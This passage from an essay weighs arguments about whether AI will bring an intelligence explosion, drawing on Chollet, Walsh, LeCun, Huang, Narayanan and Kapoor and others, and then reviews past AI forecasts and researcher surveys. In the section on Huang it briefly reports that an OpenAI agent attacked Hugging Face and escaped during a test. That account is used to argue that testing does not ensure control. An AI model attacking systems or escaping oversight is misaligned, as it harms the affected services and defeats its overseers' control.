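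Yudkowsky also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Within days, and without studying any human games, it surpassed the skill people had developed over thousands of years. This shows that a machine can sometimes do without civilisation's stored knowledge. But the rules of Go are complete, so the program could practise in a perfect simulation of the game. A machine designed to cure a disease or build a factory has no perfect simulation to practise in, so Chollet's point about situations still largely applies.

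Chollet's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that the feedback loop Good described already exists, because people have always used their tools and knowledge to make better ones. In science, the clearest case, the number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially, but by his estimate, important discoveries have arrived at a roughly constant rate. This happens, he argued, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and larger fields need more coordination. He expected a superhuman machine to join this process and run into the same bottlenecks.

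Yudkowsky answered that the human brain has hardly changed during all this time. Civilisation has improved nearly everything that contributes to research except the researchers' own brains, so its history does not show what would happen if those improved too. This is a fair reply to Chollet's evidence against an explosion, but it is not evidence for one.

The history is also less smooth than Chollet suggests. The economist Robin Hanson has estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years after the invention of farming, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Growth was fairly steady within each period, as Chollet would expect, but it sped up enormously at both transitions.

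### Walsh's dog and the ability to improve

In 2017, Walsh predicted that superhuman machines were 30 or 40 years away, but he denied that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. Two of his arguments concern what intelligence is, and the others concern its limits and diminishing returns.

The first disputed argument is that a singularity will come because silicon is faster than neurons. Walsh responded with Vinge's own example of a dog whose thinking is sped up, which would still be unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence depends on many things besides speed, including years of experience and training, and Walsh saw no reason to assume that a higher clock speed could replace them.

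This is a good objection to arguments that rely on speed alone, but it is weaker against a machine that already matches a competent researcher, which would start well above the level of a dog. Persistence may also go further than Walsh expected. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel attributes AI's recent success in mathematics partly to "incredible persistence", which lets it find results that people could have reached but had not. He expects the same approach to work in AI research.

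Walsh's other argument, which he considered one of the strongest, was that being intelligent at a task is different from being able to improve one's intelligence at it. He was replying to Chalmers, who thought it likely that once machine learning produced human-level AI, people would soon improve the learning algorithm and get something better. Walsh pointed out that learning algorithms had improved slowly and with difficulty, and that they often reach a level on a particular task where further adjustment doesn't help. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved deep learning itself. People can also learn a new skill fairly easily but find it hard to become better at learning in general, and average IQ has risen only slowly over the past century.

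The distinction is sound, but it matters less when the task is AI research. A program that writes code and runs experiments can help design its successor, which a speech recogniser cannot do. METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in early November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as a year before. According to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), more computing power for training did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

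That 80% is a guess, as METR acknowledges, and Noahpinion points out that the report relies on Anthropic's private data and the company's own measure of capability. In 2017 Walsh could truthfully write that every improvement to deep learning came from human effort, but that would no longer be true even if the share were much smaller than 80%. His distinction still holds in a narrower form, because a system can help improve AI without being able to do all the work. Even if AI does help, its help may shrink with each round of improvement.

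### An argument that human-level AI is impossible

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. That would rule out a singularity.

Landgrebe and Smith start from the premise that human intelligence is a capacity of the brain and nervous system, which together form a *complex system*. By this they mean a system that exchanges energy with its surroundings, whose parts change as they interact, and whose behaviour depends on its history and context. They argue that a computer can run only mathematical models, and that scientists cannot write and solve equations that capture such a system. Scientists can train a statistical model on examples of the system's behaviour, but that works reliably only if future cases resemble the examples,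 and a complex system keeps producing cases that do not. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no computer will ever contain an adequate model of human intelligence, though they allow that machines can excel at narrow tasks with fixed rules, such as chess.

The argument does not show that a machine must model the brain to match what it can do. The atmosphere is also a complex system, and nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon six months from now, but a good computer model of the atmosphere still produces realistic weather. Similarly, an AI system only has to say something at least as useful as what a particular person would say, without predicting that person's words. Landgrebe and Smith would need a separate proof that no program can do this.

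Their book also makes testable claims. One chapter argues that machines will not master human language, because conversation depends on context in ways that no training data can capture. Machines now hold long conversations on almost any subject. Even Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks today's systems are a dead end, would use them to understand and produce language in his own plan for future AI, according to 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, a Taiwanese report on an interview with him. Defenders of the book can say that this is fluency rather than mastery, but their claim can then be tested only if they say what a machine that had mastered language would do differently.

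On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the 17-million-line proof after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

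Those checks establish that the proof is correct, but the main evidence for who found it is Alpöge's own account. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He has an interest in the claim, since his employer had listed its shares the day before his announcement. Still, it would be odd for a mathematician to play down his own part in such an important proof.

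Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably answer that proofs follow fixed rules, as chess does, so their theory allows a machine to find one. But Claude had no earlier proofs of the Riemann hypothesis to learn from, so a system trained on examples can evidently go well beyond them in at least one field. If the theory allows for this, it rules out much less than the book's title suggests.

Their argument is stronger for robots. 鉅亨網 describes a 2025 study, *VLATest*, of seven systems that control robots by combining vision, language and action. The systems' success rates fell sharply when the researchers changed the lighting or moved the camera. Landgrebe and Smith predict this kind of failure when new situations differ from the training data. The result is evidence of a serious weakness in these seven systems, but it does not show that engineers can't fix it.

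### LeCun's strange superintelligence

The proof also set off a public argument about superintelligence. On 22 November, Musk declared on X that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed his readers to the singularity. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not say which model he meant and gave no specific evidence. LeCun replied the same day that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence," according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He pointed out that nobody has a car that can drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and companies have billions of hours of training data. He also said that no robot comes close to what an untrained eight-year-old can do.

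Someone on X answered that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. The Vietnamese article *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* reports a similar calculation by LeCun. A typical large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT, learns from about 20 trillion tokens of text, or some 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about two megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 115 terabytes in total. The comparison with 20 hours of driving lessons is therefore unfair, because it ignores the data the teenager had already taken in. But the calculation supports LeCun's larger point that children learn about the physical world from a source that text does not replace.

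LeCun's reply to Musk is good because superintelligence requires breadth, and a system that cannot foresee what will happen on an ordinary road lacks it. The reply is much weaker against the idea of an intelligence explosion, because Chan and colleagues' argument requires a machine that is good at AI research, and most of that work is done on a computer.

LeCun says that LLMs cannot imagine the consequences of an action, as people do when they decide whether to cross a road now or wait. In his view, LLMs reproduce the way people write about consequences without simulating the consequences themselves. He also says that they cannot plan properly, because they look for the text that sounds most like a good plan. When asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, many LLMs recommend walking because it is so close, even though the car has to get there too. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun,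 “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) reports that he said at Sciences Po in Paris in September that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. He proposes to combine them with *world models*, which learn to predict what happens next in an environment.

The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) reports another of LeCun's objections. Paraphrasing the psychologist Jean Piaget, he argues that intelligence is what you do when you don't know, and that LLMs mostly draw on what they have learned. The Riemann proof is a problem for this view, because whoever or whatever found it did something that nobody knew how to do.

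LeCun can reply that LLMs will handle language, code and mathematics, while other systems handle planning in the physical world. But AI researchers spend much of their time on code and mathematics. If LLMs are good at both, they could speed up the search for the systems that LeCun thinks will replace them.

He does not think superhuman machines are ridiculous. "Eventually, machines will surpass human intelligence," he said in 2024, though he expected it to take a while (Hindustan Times, *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk*). He also predicts that by early 2027 everyone will see that AI needs a new approach, even if nobody has a finished one. The evidence that his own approach will work is still modest. A world model called LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of attempts at simple control tasks, but it is a very small system, and the tasks are far simpler than driving a car.

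### Huang's ordinary engineering

Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, is more scornful than LeCun. In January 2026, he said he saw no researchers with a reasonable ability to create "god AI", a system that understands everything supremely well, from human language to proteins and physics. If it ever comes, he said, it will be on a biblical or galactic timescale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*. By September, he was putting the chance of an AI doomsday at zero. Someone who expects a benign singularity, as Altman does, could agree with that, because it is a claim about catastrophe.

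His remarks on recursive self-improvement are more relevant. *黄仁勋发声* (龙, 2026), a Chinese account of a conference in Los Angeles, reports that he called it a collection of sensible methods, such as reinforcement learning, synthetic data and having a model reflect on its own work. He complained that some people had weaponized the term to suggest that the technology would spiral out of control. He said a company can improve its models this way internally but has to test each product before releasing it.

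Huang is right that self-improvement is not mysterious. But an intelligence explosion would also be ordinary engineering, done very quickly, so his description cannot be used to predict how fast self-improvement will go. Testing systems before release does not ensure that they can be controlled, either. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test, the stage at which Huang expects engineers to catch such problems.

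He also listed failed predictions. Radiologists still have jobs, and AI did not write 90% of all code within six to twelve months. Although these forecasts have a poor record, the one about code looks better than he suggests. It was wrong about the world overall, but it was close, if somewhat early, at Anthropic, where Claude now writes most of the code.

At the same conference, Huang said that superintelligence already exists in narrow fields, such as self-driving cars, which he said have a tenth as many accidents as human drivers. Two months later, LeCun cited the same technology as evidence that superintelligence does not exist. Both may be right about the facts, since a car can be very safe on the roads it knows and still be unable to drive everywhere. But Huang's use of the word would also cover a pocket calculator, because it leaves out the breadth that makes superintelligence worth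 arguing about.

### Myths and motives

Some critics see the singularity as a religious myth. The philosopher John Gray wrote that it echoes apocalyptic myths in which a world-changing event is about to interrupt history, and the journalist Alex Beam compared it to the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven. The resemblance is especially clear in Kurzweil's version. He gives a date for the transformation, expects it to overcome the limits of the human body, and hopes to live to see it.

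But people can believe something true for bad reasons. Johannes Kepler looked for mathematical order in the movements of the planets partly because he thought God had put it there, and his laws of planetary motion were correct. Likewise, believers' hopes have no bearing on whether Good's argument is sound. If it has a false premise, critics can point to that premise.

Motives matter more when somebody asks to be believed on authority. People have announced the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so someone's certainty about it now is weak evidence. It is also weak evidence when the person stands to gain money or status. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Huang thinks AI leaders who warn of disaster have ulterior motives, and LeCun accuses them of wrapping themselves in ethics and of having an enormous superiority complex. Clark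 (2026), in *Import AI 477*, calls himself both a narrator of events in AI and an agent behind them. These are reasons to check what such people say and to give little weight to declarations made without evidence.

The sceptics' claims are also worth checking, because some sceptics have commercial interests too. Huang's company sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown, and LeCun runs AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to LLMs. Having those interests doesn't make them wrong.

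### Sixty years without an explosion

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis regards talk of superintelligence as a distraction from the power of large technology companies. He observes that no intelligence explosion has occurred in the sixty years since Good's paper. He writes that human researchers devised every major advance in AI between 2023 and 2025, and that experiments in self-improvement produced modest gains for a cycle or two before levelling off.

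He supports this with two charts, but both are weak evidence. One shows spending on AI research rising from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But gains have to shrink as scores approach 100%, however capable the systems become. The other chart shows AI progress as a smooth line with no sign of self-improvement. El Louadi calculated this line from the growth of computing power, not from measurements of AI progress. His formula assumes a steady relationship between the two, so the line would have been just as smooth if AI had already begun to speed up its own development.

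METR's report has since weakened El Louadi's claim that people alone drive progress, although it does not show that a model has invented a new AI design and put it into practice. He is still right on his central point that nobody has seen AI systems build better ones, generation after generation, without people directing the work.

But the figure of sixty years is misleading, because Good's argument is about what happens once machines can design machines well, and for nearly all of that time no machine could do significant AI research. The period in which an explosion could have started but didn't is at most a few years long.

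## Superhuman machines without a singularity, and the case for suspending judgement

Some researchers expect machines to become more intelligent than people, but don't expect a singularity, in which machines would improve themselves at runaway speed. Others think nobody understands intelligence well enough to say how far machines can go.

### Walsh's gradual route

Walsh, who expected superhuman AI around the middle of the century, thought people might have to "painfully" program much of it themselves. In that case, machines would pass the human level through decades of engineering, much as aircraft passed the speed of birds, and nothing special would happen at that point.

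Bostrom wrote in 2002 that machines and people would probably be roughly matched in intelligence for only a short time. Walsh replied that human intelligence is one part of a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and that Copernicus and Darwin should have taught people not to think they are special. He also found it unclear whether a machine would have to exceed the intelligence of an average person or of the cleverest person who ever lived.

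This is a good answer to anyone who treats the human level as a natural threshold. But the level also matters because humans currently do the AI research. When a machine improves from slightly worse than these researchers to as good as them, it can replace them instead of just helping them, and its developer can run thousands of copies. Progress could therefore change pace near the human level even if that level is not a natural threshold.

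Walsh expected diminishing returns to prevent runaway growth in machine intelligence. If the gains halve each time, he wrote, the system will never get beyond doubling its intelligence. This assumes a first improvement of 50%. If the first improvement were 500%, the system's intelligence would approach eleven times its starting level. Diminishing returns of this kind rule out endless growth, but they don't rule out machines far more intelligent than people.

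### AI as normal technology

In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known statement of gradualism, *AI as Normal Technology*, through the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that he and Kapoor were "not AI skeptics" and that AI would transform the world over decades rather than months or years.

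They expect this to take so long because a better AI model changes little by itself. Someone has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to reorganise around it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) compared this last stage to the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove all the machinery through belts and gears. Owners first tried replacing the engine with electric power, which did not work well. The benefits came when they moved power to wherever they needed it and laid out the whole factory around the assembly line, and learning to do that took 40 years.

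Narayanan also reported measurements that help explain why companies have been slow to hand work over to AI. If an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a company can safely give it those tasks. But if the agent fails unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, the company has to check all its work. Agent benchmarks usually give both agents the same score. Narayanan's team measured accuracy and reliability separately in models released over about two years, and found that accuracy had risen sharply but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

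In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that they had barely mentioned recursive self-improvement because an AI system can improve its own design but cannot remove obstacles outside it. New medical treatments, for example, often need clinical trials that involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years.

This argument is much stronger on how fast the world will change than on how intelligent machines will become. A machine could be far better than any chemist at designing drugs and still have to wait for clinical trials. If it were equally good at nearly everything else, it would be a superintelligence despite the delay. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accuse people who fear a catastrophe of confusing capability with power. The distinction is useful, but it also means that limits on an AI system's power are not limits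 on its intelligence.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives a reason to expect capability itself to grow slowly. He argues that nobody can become good at solving problems without a supply of them, and that the only source is laborious contact with the real world. If he is right, an AI company that automated all its research would still have to use its systems in hospitals, courts and factories before they became good at everything. The argument is plausible for jobs where mistakes come to light only after months or years, but less so for mathematics and programming, where a computer can generate problems and check the answers without any contact with the real world.

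Unlike Walsh, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that machines working alone will surpass people at most things. They call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Like Chollet, they think people's performance depends mostly on learning and tools, not on biology. A visitor from the ancient past would find modern people superintelligent, although modern brains are no better than ancient ones. AI is another such tool, so better AI makes people more capable too. Narayanan hopes people who use AI will stay ahead of AI systems acting alone.

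That can happen only while the person contributes something the machine lacks. A weak chess player who overrules a strong program makes the team worse. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is far better than people at chess, but they think few real tasks are like it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction fails, that could prove them wrong. The persuasion prediction is hard to settle, since an AI system could win every debate without getting anyone to act against their own interests.

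*AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI's impacts can arrive gradually without AI being much like earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word for AI if it develops over a few decades into something that can take over much of human work. Both are fair criticisms of Narayanan and Kapoor's title, and the two concede that "AI as Technology" would have been better. But neither criticism shows that the change will be sudden.

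Self-improvement is a bigger difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2025, they wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, though they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. They added that if they were wrong, they would probably be completely wrong. By July 2026, Narayanan was saying that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still argued that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. But the qualification makes their view depend on a question they had set aside. Their own evidence on that question comes from two case studies, from which they concluded in August that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, according to their list of essays, *At a glance*.

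### Smith on why the explosion may not matter

The economist Noah Smith made a different gradualist argument on his blog in November 2026. He did not side with either Ramez Naam, a technology writer who thinks diminishing returns make an intelligence explosion unlikely soon, or Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI research to take off as mathematics has. Smith argued that the answer matters less than people think. In about three years, AI has gone from being unable to add reliably to solving problems that no human mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. If progress merely continues at this rate, he expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, and probably in robotics too.

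He also thinks slowing AI down would do little to prevent an explosion. If one is possible, it will start when AI reaches some level of capability, and halving the rate of progress would only delay that, say from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. Preventing it would require stopping progress altogether, which Smith does not believe governments could do.

Smith is right that machines could become far more intelligent than people without an intelligence explosion. But by his own reasoning, it still matters whether one happens. He accepts that if progress is steady, slowing it down might give researchers time to make AI safe. If progress explodes, he thinks their work will immediately fall behind. If he is right, the value of a slowdown depends on which kind of progress is coming, so governments have good reason to want to know. A decade between human-level AI and superintelligence would also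 let people find and correct mistakes that they might miss in ten months.

Smith bases his forecast on the steady rise in AI capability scores, which he extrapolates past the human level. A year earlier, in *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith (2025) was less sure that anyone could reason about such things. At first blush, what a godlike AI would do seemed "utterly unknowable" to him, as if ants five million years ago had wondered what humans would one day do to their anthills.

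### The argument from missing theory

Winikoff (2017), an information scientist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, doubted whether anyone can tell that minds far above the human level are possible. People know that human-level intelligence is possible because they have it. He wrote of superintelligence, "we do not even know that", and nobody knows whether intelligence has an upper limit.

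The case for suspending judgement goes like this:

1. Nobody can forecast the limits of a thing without a theory of it.
2. No accepted theory of intelligence or imagination exists.
3. So nobody can forecast the limits of machine intelligence.

The claim that no theory exists is easy to accept, because researchers do not even agree on what intelligence is. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu complained that people were equating intelligence with autonomous, goal-driven behaviour, which plants and insects also show. As for imagination, Narayanan says that scientists do not understand human creativity well enough to devise clear tests for it in machines.

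The claim that a forecast needs a theory is more doubtful, though partly right. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and engineers kept improving on it for more than a century without a correct theory of heat. It would have been wrong to say in 1750 that nobody could predict better engines until physicists understood heat.

In 1824, however, the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that every heat engine has a maximum efficiency, which depends only on the temperatures of its hot and cold sides. In modern terms, the maximum is 1 − *T*c/*T*h, where *T*h is the hot temperature and *T*c the cold one, both measured from absolute zero. An engine with a boiler at 150°C and a condenser at 40°C can therefore turn at most 26% of its heat into work. Nobody could have worked out that limit from records of how much coal earlier engines had burned, however long or careful the records were.

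Trends in computing have the same weakness. Walsh cited Moore's law and Koomey's law, according to which the number of calculations a computer can do with a given amount of energy has doubled every 19 months since the 1950s. Both worked well for decades, and nobody needed a theory of intelligence to use them. But Jonathan Koomey later found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000, a slowdown that the earlier data had not indicated.

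Winikoff gives the example of a skydiver, who is falling at about 35 kilometres an hour after one second. Extending that trend for a minute gives about 2,100 kilometres an hour, but air resistance normally stops the acceleration at around 200. The example shows why an early trend can mislead. It does not suggest that the limit on intelligence is close, though, because limits can move when conditions change. In 2012, Felix Baumgartner jumped from the stratosphere, where the air is thin, and fell at more than 1,300 kilometres an hour.

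A theory of the task can also show that a limit exists, without a theory of intelligence. Tiny errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until they ruin a weather forecast, so even the most intelligent mind could not predict the exact weather a year ahead. Narayanan uses this example and claims that a surprising number of tasks are like it, with people already close to the limit. That may be true of predicting elections, but nobody has a theory of elections comparable to the theory of the atmosphere. For most tasks, his claim is as much a guess as the claim that machines could do vastly better.

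### Possibility, ceiling and date

We can show that something is possible without the missing theory. Birds showed that flight was possible long before anyone understood aerodynamics, and programs that beat every human at chess and Go show that machines can be superhuman at single tasks. Broad superiority requires less of an advance than Winikoff suggests, because a machine that only matched the best chemist at chemistry, the best lawyer at law and so on would already be more capable overall than any person who has ever lived. The argument leaves open whether a machine could far surpass the best person in every one of those fields.

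Winikoff went too far when he wrote that people could just as well worry about cats developing telepathy and taking over the world. Biologists have good reasons to think that cats will not do this. He himself says that nobody knows the limits of intelligence, and not knowing them gives us no more reason to think they are low than to think they are high.

The case for suspending judgement is strongest about the upper limit of intelligence. Kurzweil has no theory that implies a billionfold increase in intelligence, and Narayanan has none that shows that people are near the limit at most tasks. Walsh's position is more defensible, because he saw no reason to believe that human intelligence is close to the limit and little reason to believe that the limit is far above it.

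Some predicted dates are easier to justify than others. A forecaster who extends a trend a few years ahead to a specific task may do well. Even Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo made in 2021 about AI in 2026 "eerily accurate", although his predictions about its effects on society were mostly wrong. He may have been lucky, but his success shows that a forecast can be accurate without a theory. A date for superintelligence is much harder to justify, because the forecaster has to assume that there is no limit between today's systems and that level.

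Narayanan and Kapoor suspend judgement about the more distant future. They describe a world with far more advanced AI than today's, but of what comes after it they write, "We do not know." They argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but would have wasted their time trying to predict computers.

### An official range

Governments have received similar advice about a much shorter period. The nations that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned a series of scientific reports. The latest, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, was published in February. More than 100 experts contributed to it and had full control over its content, though 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel.

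The experts concluded that progress up to 2030 could plausibly "slow or plateau", continue at current rates or "accelerate dramatically", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. Progress might plateau because of shortages of data or energy, or accelerate if AI helps to develop better AI. The experts also set out four OECD scenarios, which another law firm, Trowers & Hamlins, summarises. In the lowest, capabilities stall and AI systems remain unreliable. In the second, they become useful assistants that still struggle to learn and act independently. In the third, they become expert collaborators that can do professional work with little supervision. In the highest, they match or surpass people at any intellectual work that can be done remotely, and pursue broad goals by themselves.

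This is a very wide range for less than five years. The experts did not suspend judgement completely, since they considered current trends consistent with continued improvement. Their lowest scenario also combines capability and reliability, which Narayanan's measurements separate, showing that capabilities can rise quickly while reliability barely improves. Even their highest scenario stops at or somewhat above the human level, so the range is not evidence about a ceiling on machine intelligence.

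Events since February may also have narrowed the range. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl admitted in an earlier article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, that the field moves too quickly for a yearly report. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than a year before. This makes it hard to believe that a plateau had already begun, though one could still begin before 2030.

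A large committee can produce a wide range even if each member is confident, because the members may disagree. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, also signed the September paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, whose expectations for automated AI research are much closer to the top of the range than the bottom.

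## What professionals have predicted, and how well

Committees such as Bengio's give ranges, but individual researchers have been naming dates since the 1950s. Some of those dates have passed, so anyone can check whether the predictions were right. Researchers have also studied collections of these forecasts and surveyed thousands of their colleagues.

### Dated predictions

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, and his colleague Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took until 1997. In 1965, Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. By 1985, the most successful AI programs were expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to narrow jobs such as checking orders for computer parts. Good's 1965 forecast of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 also failed.

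The roboticist Hans Moravec did better at predicting computer speed. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about ten trillion calculations a second, and he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010. Supercomputers reached it in the early 2000s, but none was nearly as intelligent as a person. In *Robot* (1999), he expected robots to match people by about 2040.

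In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who studied AI forecasts for two research institutes, separate "grind", which is progress through hard work and money, from "insight", which needs a new idea. People predict grind fairly well. Even video games, which involve plenty of creative work, usually come out within a reasonable time of the announced date. Hardly anyone can predict insight. Armstrong and Sotala chose the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs insight and took its age as a hint that nobody was about to solve it, but the proof came 14 years later. Moravec's hardware forecast was about grind, while a forecast that human-level AI will arrive once computers are fast enough assumes that no insight is missing.

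Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right about the first date, and the second is still a few years away. Kurzweil's two predictions are also still open. He has said for decades that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine must convince people in conversation that it is human. In 2002 he bet on this with Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, and they agreed on the rules in advance, including two-hour interviews. His prediction of a singularity in 2045 will be much harder to settle, because nobody has agreed on a test for it.

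### Predictions of "never"

Some predictions that machines would not do something have also been wrong. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would need general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The astrophysicist Piet Hut then told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later.

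David Levy, a Scottish chess master, made a sceptical prediction with a deadline and did better than Hofstadter. In 1968 he bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978. His prediction was easier to get right because it covered only the chess programs of the next decade, rather than every chess program anyone would ever write.

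These stories are a poor sample of what researchers believed, because people retell the most spectacular failures. In the early 1970s, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled more than sixty computer scientists. Most of them, correctly, did not expect human-level AI by 2014, but hardly anyone quotes them.

### The study of 95 forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, made from 1950 onwards, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the middle. If someone gave a date only for a machine somewhat below or above the human level, he used that date unchanged.

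They then calculated how far away each forecaster expected AI to be. Of the 62 predictions they labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away. So did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%), and 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from those that had failed. They also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasters whose lifespan they could estimate, only 12 gave a date within five years of their expected death.

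Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and laypeople rests on a mistake. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, found that their spreadsheet had no column for whether somebody was an expert. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column they seem to have used recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than, for instance, a model or an argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a layperson. Kurzweil, Good, Moravec and two others were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

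Armstrong then regrouped the data by profession, which showed differences between experts and laypeople and between two kinds of expert. People who worked specifically on human-level AI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions and more than 75 years away in only 8%. For other AI researchers, the figures were 27% and 23%, and for people who were neither researchers nor futurists, 13% and 50%. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the collection with 65 predictions, the median date in forecasts made since 2000 was 2033 for 13 researchers on human-level AI and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. The median for the "other" group was 2101, but that group had only six people, too few to support much of a conclusion.

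The correction does not show that experts are more accurate. Most of the predicted dates had not arrived, so both versions compare only how far ahead the predictions were. The best reason to doubt the experts comes from Armstrong and Sotala's review of research on expertise. Experts do well at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on, as chess players do. Forecasters of human-level AI have had no such feedback, because it has not arrived.

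### What surveys of researchers have found

People with exciting things to say are more likely to make public predictions, a problem that surveys avoid. When AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar groups, about half the surveys gave later dates, typically by roughly a decade.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the best known of the early surveys in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people and 170 replied. Those contacted included participants in two conference series, members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most cited authors in AI. The survey asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median date for a 50% chance of this was 2040, or 2050 among the most cited authors. Respondents were then asked how long superintelligence would take to follow. The median estimates were a 10% chance within two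 years and a 75% chance within 30.

AI Impacts has since asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences about two milestones. The first is "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The dates below are the years by which the researchers' combined forecast gives a milestone a 50% chance of being reached.

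| Year of survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey as the largest of its kind. AI Impacts published the 2024 answers in September 2026, when they were more than 18 months old. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, the group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

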